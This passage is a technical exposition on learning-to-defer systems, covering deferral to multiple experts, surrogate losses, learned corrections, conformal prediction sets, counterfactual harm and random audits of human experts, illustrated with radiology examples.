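The panel of five independent radiologists described earlier, each right 70 per cent of the time, is right on 83.7 per cent of films by majority vote. If one of the five is always wrong, at least three of the other four must be right, and accuracy drops to 65.2 per cent. If two are always wrong, the other three must all be right, which happens on only 34.3 per cent of films. Sending each film to one panel member at random would give 56 per cent accuracy with one member always wrong and 42 per cent with two, so majority voting is worse than random assignment only in the second case.

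Enlarging the panel helps only if the share of bad members is small. If a share $f$ of members is always wrong and the rest are right 70 per cent of the time, the expected share of correct votes is $0.7(1-f)$, which exceeds one half only when $f$ is below about 29 per cent. The majority vote of a very large panel is almost always right if $f$ is below that limit and almost always wrong if it is above.

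These figures assume that the honest members err independently. But every radiologist might instead be right on 90 per cent of clear films and 30 per cent of deceptive ones. If two thirds of films are clear and one third deceptive, each radiologist still averages 70 per cent, but they tend to make mistakes on the same films.

| Radiologists on the panel | Majority accuracy, independent errors | Majority accuracy, shared errors |
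|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 71.5% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 70.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 69.9% |

When radiologists make the same errors, a panel of nine is no better than a single radiologist. Deferral may well produce shared errors, since films that are hard for the model are often hard for people too.

### How many experts to ask

Shared errors also change the best number of readers. If we subtract two percentage points of accuracy for the cost of each reading, five readers give the best net score (73.7) when errors are independent, but one reader is best when errors are shared as in the table. A hospital can also reduce the number of readings by asking a third radiologist only when the first two disagree. With two possible answers, this gives the same decisions as a majority vote of three, but takes an average of only 2.42 readings per film when errors are independent.

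LECOMH learns how many people to ask about each image, while CL2DC picks one named expert and keeps to a target coverage. Many other methods reach a required coverage only after training, by ranking all the test cases and moving the deferral threshold. Zhang and colleagues object that this requires every case to be available before the first decision, whereas hospitals receive films one at a time. They also trained the same method for 60 and for 20 per cent coverage on colon tissue images, and found that the two versions had quite different accuracy curves when the threshold was moved afterwards.

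Deferral systems need expert answers during training as well as in use. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* reduces the number of training queries by choosing one expert at random for each case, then querying that expert with a probability that depends on how much the remaining candidate deferral rules disagree about the expert. The method matched the accuracy of training on every answer with fewer than 40 per cent of the queries.

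### When more experts make training worse

Adding an expert cannot make the best possible deferral rule worse, since the rule can ignore the newcomer. But Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, found that it can make the trained system worse. With $J$ experts of accuracy $a_j(x)$, the softmax surrogate gives label $k$ the share

$$q_k(x)=\frac{\eta_k(x)}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}a_j(x)}.$$

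For film A, with one radiologist who is right 90 per cent of the time, the two diagnoses have shares of 0.42 and 0.11. With eight such radiologists, the shares shrink to 0.10 and 0.02. The order is the same, but the gap is much smaller and harder to learn from limited data, so the classifier fits poorly.

In one test, Liu and colleagues gave an ImageNet classifier a growing number of simulated specialists in different dog breeds. The system's error rate rose from 42.7 per cent with four specialists to 48.0 per cent with twenty. With a related surrogate, which trains a separate yes-or-no score for every label and expert, it rose from 45.8 to 66.6 per cent. The softmax surrogate's error rate also rose with real annotators of mouse-bone images, from 15.2 per cent with two experts to 16.7 per cent with eight.

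The proposed remedy, PiCCE, rewards only one expert per training case: of those who answered correctly, the one the network currently scores highest. The denominator then becomes 1 plus the probability that at least one expert is right, so it never exceeds 2. With PiCCE, the softmax error rate was 41.3 per cent with twenty dog specialists and 13.4 per cent with eight mouse-bone annotators.

Liu and colleagues prove that PiCCE is consistent if the best expert is unique and would add more correct answers to any group of colleagues than any other expert would. This condition can fail when experts complement each other in ways that the film does not show. For example, on films of one kind with many possible diagnoses, radiologist A might be right 50 per cent of the time and B and C 45 per cent each. If B and C are never right on the same film, and each is right on half of the films that A reads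 correctly, then B and C together cover every film that any of the three reads correctly. The softmax loss is lower when the rewards fall on fewer experts, so minimising it sends these films to B or C instead of A, which lowers accuracy by five percentage points.

In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates*, Montreuil and colleagues raise a related objection about training. Whenever PiCCE rewards one correct expert, it pushes down the scores of the other correct ones, so an early lead can become permanent. In their simulation, PiCCE never chose a rare specialist on cases that the specialist and a rival both answered correctly. They propose to separate the estimates altogether, with a softmax $p(x)$ for the labels and an independent probability $u_j(x)$ for each expert. With $t_j=1$ if expert $j$ was right and 0 otherwise, the loss is

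$$-\log p_y(x)-\frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big[t_j\log u_j(x)+(1-t_j)\log(1-u_j(x))\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight on learning about the experts. On CIFAR-10 with 32 largely redundant simulated experts, this method scored 91.9 per cent, compared with 85.9 for PiCCE and 90.8 for a classifier alone. The gain over using no experts at all was therefore about one point. Separate estimates have a further advantage that these tests did not measure. A false record about one radiologist distorts only that radiologist's estimate, except through any network layers that the estimates share.

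### Treating an answer as evidence

A radiologist who is right on only 20 per cent of films in a two-answer task is useless under plain deferral. But anyone who knows this figure can reverse each answer and be right 80 per cent of the time.

Reversal is a special case of Bayes' rule. If the expert's accuracy $a$ is the same whichever answer is correct, a "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by $a/(1-a)$, and a "no" divides them by it. Suppose the model gives a film a 60 per cent probability of pneumonia. A "no" from this radiologist, who is right 20 per cent of the time, raises the probability to 86 per cent, and a "yes" lowers it to 27 per cent. In a vote that weights independent members by the logarithm of $a/(1-a)$, a member who is right half the time gets zero weight, and one who is right 20 per cent of the time gets a negative weight. The member of the panel of five who was always wrong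 would become the most useful.

All of this depends on the expert continuing to behave as before. If the radiologist improves to 80 per cent, or a saboteur discovers the reversal and starts telling the truth, the reversed answers are right only 20 per cent of the time. If the model alone is right 60 per cent of the time, reversal is more accurate than the model only when the chance that the old pattern persists is above two thirds. There is also less to gain when there are many possible labels, because ruling out one of a hundred answers leaves 99. Correction then requires a record of which wrong answers the expert tends to give, which the softmax surrogate discards.

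### Learning a correction during use

In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil and colleagues learn corrections for numerical answers, such as temperature forecasts. The system has its own prediction $h$. Before it buys an answer $M$ from an expert, it fixes a correction function $\Delta$, and its final prediction is

$$\hat Y=M+\Delta(M-h).$$

In the experiments, $\Delta$ is a cubic polynomial, which can remove a constant bias, rescale the expert's disagreement with the model, or treat large disagreements differently from small ones.

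In one example, the true value is 0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability and the model always predicts 0, so its squared error is 0.09. Under some known conditions, the expert's answer is always 0.2 too high, which gives a squared error of 0.04. If consulting the expert adds a penalty of 0.06, using the raw answer gives a total loss of 0.10, which is more than the model's 0.09, so the system should rely on the model. Subtracting 0.2 from the expert's answer removes its error and lowers the total loss to 0.06, so the system should consult the expert.

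The system can miss this opportunity while it is still learning, because its first corrections are poor and make the expert look too expensive. If it stops buying the expert's answers, it gets no more data to improve the correction. The algorithm therefore estimates how accurate the expert would be after the best available correction, and adds a bonus for experts it is uncertain about. It also fits two corrections, one to the expert's own record and one to the combined records of all experts, and mixes them according to their past accuracy.

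Montreuil and colleagues prove that, with high probability, regret grows no faster than $\sqrt T\log(T+1)$. Regret is measured against an oracle that knows the true probabilities but must also choose the expert and the correction before seeing the answer. The proof assumes bounded errors, a fixed formula for each expert's best correction, and known features that predict the remaining error linearly. The constants are large. In the worked example, with a regularisation weight of 1 and a failure probability of 5 per cent, the part of the bound that covers learning the correction is about 1,190 over 10,000 rounds, which exceeds the model's total squared error of 900 over the same rounds.

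In tests, the method had a lower total cost than seven alternatives that use expert answers unchanged. It beat the best of them by 7.3 per cent on weather data from Jena and by 1.7 to 2.7 per cent on three other datasets. Most of the gain probably comes from the correction, because when other selection rules used the same correction, the method matched the best of them on three datasets and beat it on one. Raising the fee for consulting an expert fiftyfold on the Jena data cut the share of rounds in which the method bought an answer from 96 to 0.1 per cent and almost eliminated its lead.

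The experts were simulated sensors and trained models, which do not react to being corrected. A human forecaster whose forecasts are always two degrees too high might hear about the correction and start subtracting two degrees. The system's forecasts would then be two degrees too low until it relearned the correction.

### Choosing what the expert sees

Giving an expert better information beforehand can also improve the answer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing an expert and an information source together. For each expert, the best rule finds the source, or no source, with the lowest total of expected errors and fees, and then compares the experts on that total. For example, radiologist A might misread 15 per cent of films without the patient's history and 5 per cent with it, while B misreads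 12 and 11 per cent. If the fee for the history is equivalent to two percentage points of error, the system should buy the history and send the film to A, although B is more accurate without it.

Training separate scores for the expert and the source, then multiplying their losses, can give the wrong answer. In the paper's example, the first expert has a penalty of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the second has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is therefore the first expert without advice. With exponential losses, however, the method rates the experts at 0.60 and 0.40, where lower is better, and picks the second. The first expert's rating is worse because it includes the 0.90 penalty for using advice, even though nobody would choose that option.

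Scoring every expert–source pair as a separate option avoids this error, but the estimates can be noisy when each training record includes only some sources. If each record includes one of four sources at random, 1,000 records might estimate a pair's expected loss with a standard error of 0.055, more than half of which comes from the random gaps. To reduce this noise, the paper uses one expert working without advice as a reference, because that expert's result is available on every record. The method estimates how often a pair fails when the reference is right and when it is wrong. If those rates are 10 and 60 per cent and the reference is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the pair fails on 20 per cent of cases overall.

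With complete training records, this method had the lowest average loss at every fee on both the fact-checking dataset FEVER and a second dataset. The researchers measured loss on the same development data they used to choose the reference expert, so the results may be slightly optimistic. The theory also treats each expert as a fixed function of the information supplied, which is a strong assumption about a person.

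### Restricting experts to a conformal set

A conformal prediction set is a list of possible labels that contains the correct one at a rate the developer chooses. To build one, the developer needs a classifier and calibration cases with known labels. Each calibration case is scored as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. With 99 cases and a target of 95 per cent, the cutoff is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new case contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. The score for the new case's correct label is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so the set contains that label at least 95 per cent of the time.

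*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposed requiring the expert to choose a label from the prediction set, which limits the damage from a bad answer. If 60 per cent of the sets contain only the correct label, even an expert who picks a wrong label whenever possible is right in 60 per cent of cases. However, a perfect expert fails whenever the set omits the correct label.

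Limiting the expert to a set of labels chosen by the model gives the least protection when the model is unsure, because the set is then long. When there are only two possible labels, the method adds nothing to deferral based on the model's confidence, because the model has in effect decided if the set contains one label, and the expert is free to choose if it contains both.

The 95 per cent rate is also an average, so it can hold overall even if infants' films are 2 per cent of cases and only half of their sets contain the correct label. A hospital that restricts its experts only on deferred films should calibrate on those films, because the model does worse on them.

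*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) uses conformal sets to choose a group of experts for each case. Its greedy selection method outperformed simpler ways of choosing the group.

### Experiments with people

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested forced choice on 2,751 online participants, who sorted 1,200 noisy photographs into 16 categories and gave 194,407 answers in all. In the strict version, participants had to choose from a set of categories suggested by a classifier. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and name a different category. On their own, people were right 76.0 per cent of the time and the classifier 84.8 per cent.

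The strict version gave higher accuracy at every competitive setting of the target rate. Participants in the lenient version sometimes answered correctly by choosing a label outside a set that lacked the correct one, but more often they gave a wrong answer when the correct label was in the set. The participants were not specialists, and a radiologist who knows the patient may have better reasons to answer outside the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez did not test a compromise in which such answers go to a second reader.

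They also found a quick way to choose the target rate during use. It assumes that someone who picks the correct label from a long list would also pick it from a shorter one that still contains it, so one answer provides information about many settings. With 120 possible settings, this reduces the growth term in the regret bound by a factor of about five. When they scrambled the data for every image to break the assumption, the setting they found was only 3.8 per cent less accurate than the best.

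Later work extends the idea to sequences of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about fighting wildfires. Players who chose from options narrowed by an AI agent did about 30 per cent better than those who played alone, and more than 2 per cent better than the agent itself.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports experiments in which prediction sets also helped people who were free to choose answers outside them. But *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that theory does not establish how best to use such a set, particularly for an expert who knows things the model does not.

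### When the expert was right and the set was wrong

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines a case as harmed if the expert would have got it right alone but gets it wrong with the system. If removing wrong labels from the list of options never makes the correct one harder to choose, harm occurs exactly when the unaided expert is right and the prediction set lacks the correct label. A developer can then count harmed cases in records of unaided work, before anyone uses the system.

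To keep the expected rate of harm below a limit $\alpha$, the developer uses the shortest sets for which

$$\frac{\text{harmed calibration cases}+1}{n+1}\leq\alpha.$$

With $n=120$ calibration cases, a limit of 5 per cent allows five harmed cases and a limit of 1 per cent allows none.

The assumption about shorter lists concerns what the same person would have done on the same case, so no experiment can verify it. A weaker version, about average success rates, is testable but gives a much looser limit. The looser limit also counts every case that the unaided expert got wrong although the set contained the correct label, which can add up to 24 percentage points for people who are wrong 24 per cent of the time.

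In tests on the same kind of photographs, every setting that restricted people's choices caused some harm on average. A 1 per cent limit on this harm ruled out the most accurate setting, so a hospital may have to give up some accuracy to protect patients whom its radiologists would have diagnosed correctly. The guarantee requires correct calibration labels and cases that resemble the calibration data. It limits only average harm, which could all fall on one group. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) makes avoiding such harm a design principle and builds the sets from human and AI judgements together.

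Restricting the expert to a set of answers chosen by the model also shifts trust from the expert to the model. If an attacker alters a film so that the set excludes the correct diagnosis, even an honest radiologist must choose a wrong one.

### Random audits

Voting weights, corrections and conformal sets all rely on measurements that can go out of date. A hospital can check these measurements by drawing finished cases at random and comparing the answers with trusted labels, such as biopsy results or the consensus of radiologists who did not take part. The draw must be random because checking only suspicious cases does not measure overall accuracy. The radiologists being audited should not know in advance which cases the hospital will check, because a dishonest one could answer honestly only on those.

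The size of the audit depends on the fall in accuracy that it has to detect. Let $p_0$ be the expert's normal accuracy and $p_1$ the reduced accuracy. For a test that catches four falls in five and raises a false alarm one time in twenty, the usual approximation is

$$n\approx\frac{\big(1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\big)^2}{(p_0-p_1)^2}.$$

Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent requires about 69 films. An exact calculation is slightly less favourable. With 70 films and an alarm at 12 or more errors, the audit catches 77 per cent of such falls and raises a false alarm 4 per cent of the time. If a radiologist receives 100 films a day and the hospital audits 2 per cent of them, collecting 70 takes five weeks.

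Several practical problems increase the number of films needed. If the hospital does not already know the radiologist's normal accuracy, it needs about 157 films from before the suspected fall and 157 from after it. Monthly tests with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate have a 46 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an honest radiologist at least once a year. Keeping that yearly risk to 5 per cent takes about 127 films per test. If 5 per cent of the trusted labels in a two-answer task are randomly wrong, the measured fall shrinks from ten points to nine and the requirement rises from 69 films to 106.

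An audit of 70 films cannot expose the bribed radiologist described earlier, who lies on 5 films in 1,000. It has only a 30 per cent chance of including any of those films, and a single lie looks the same as an honest mistake.
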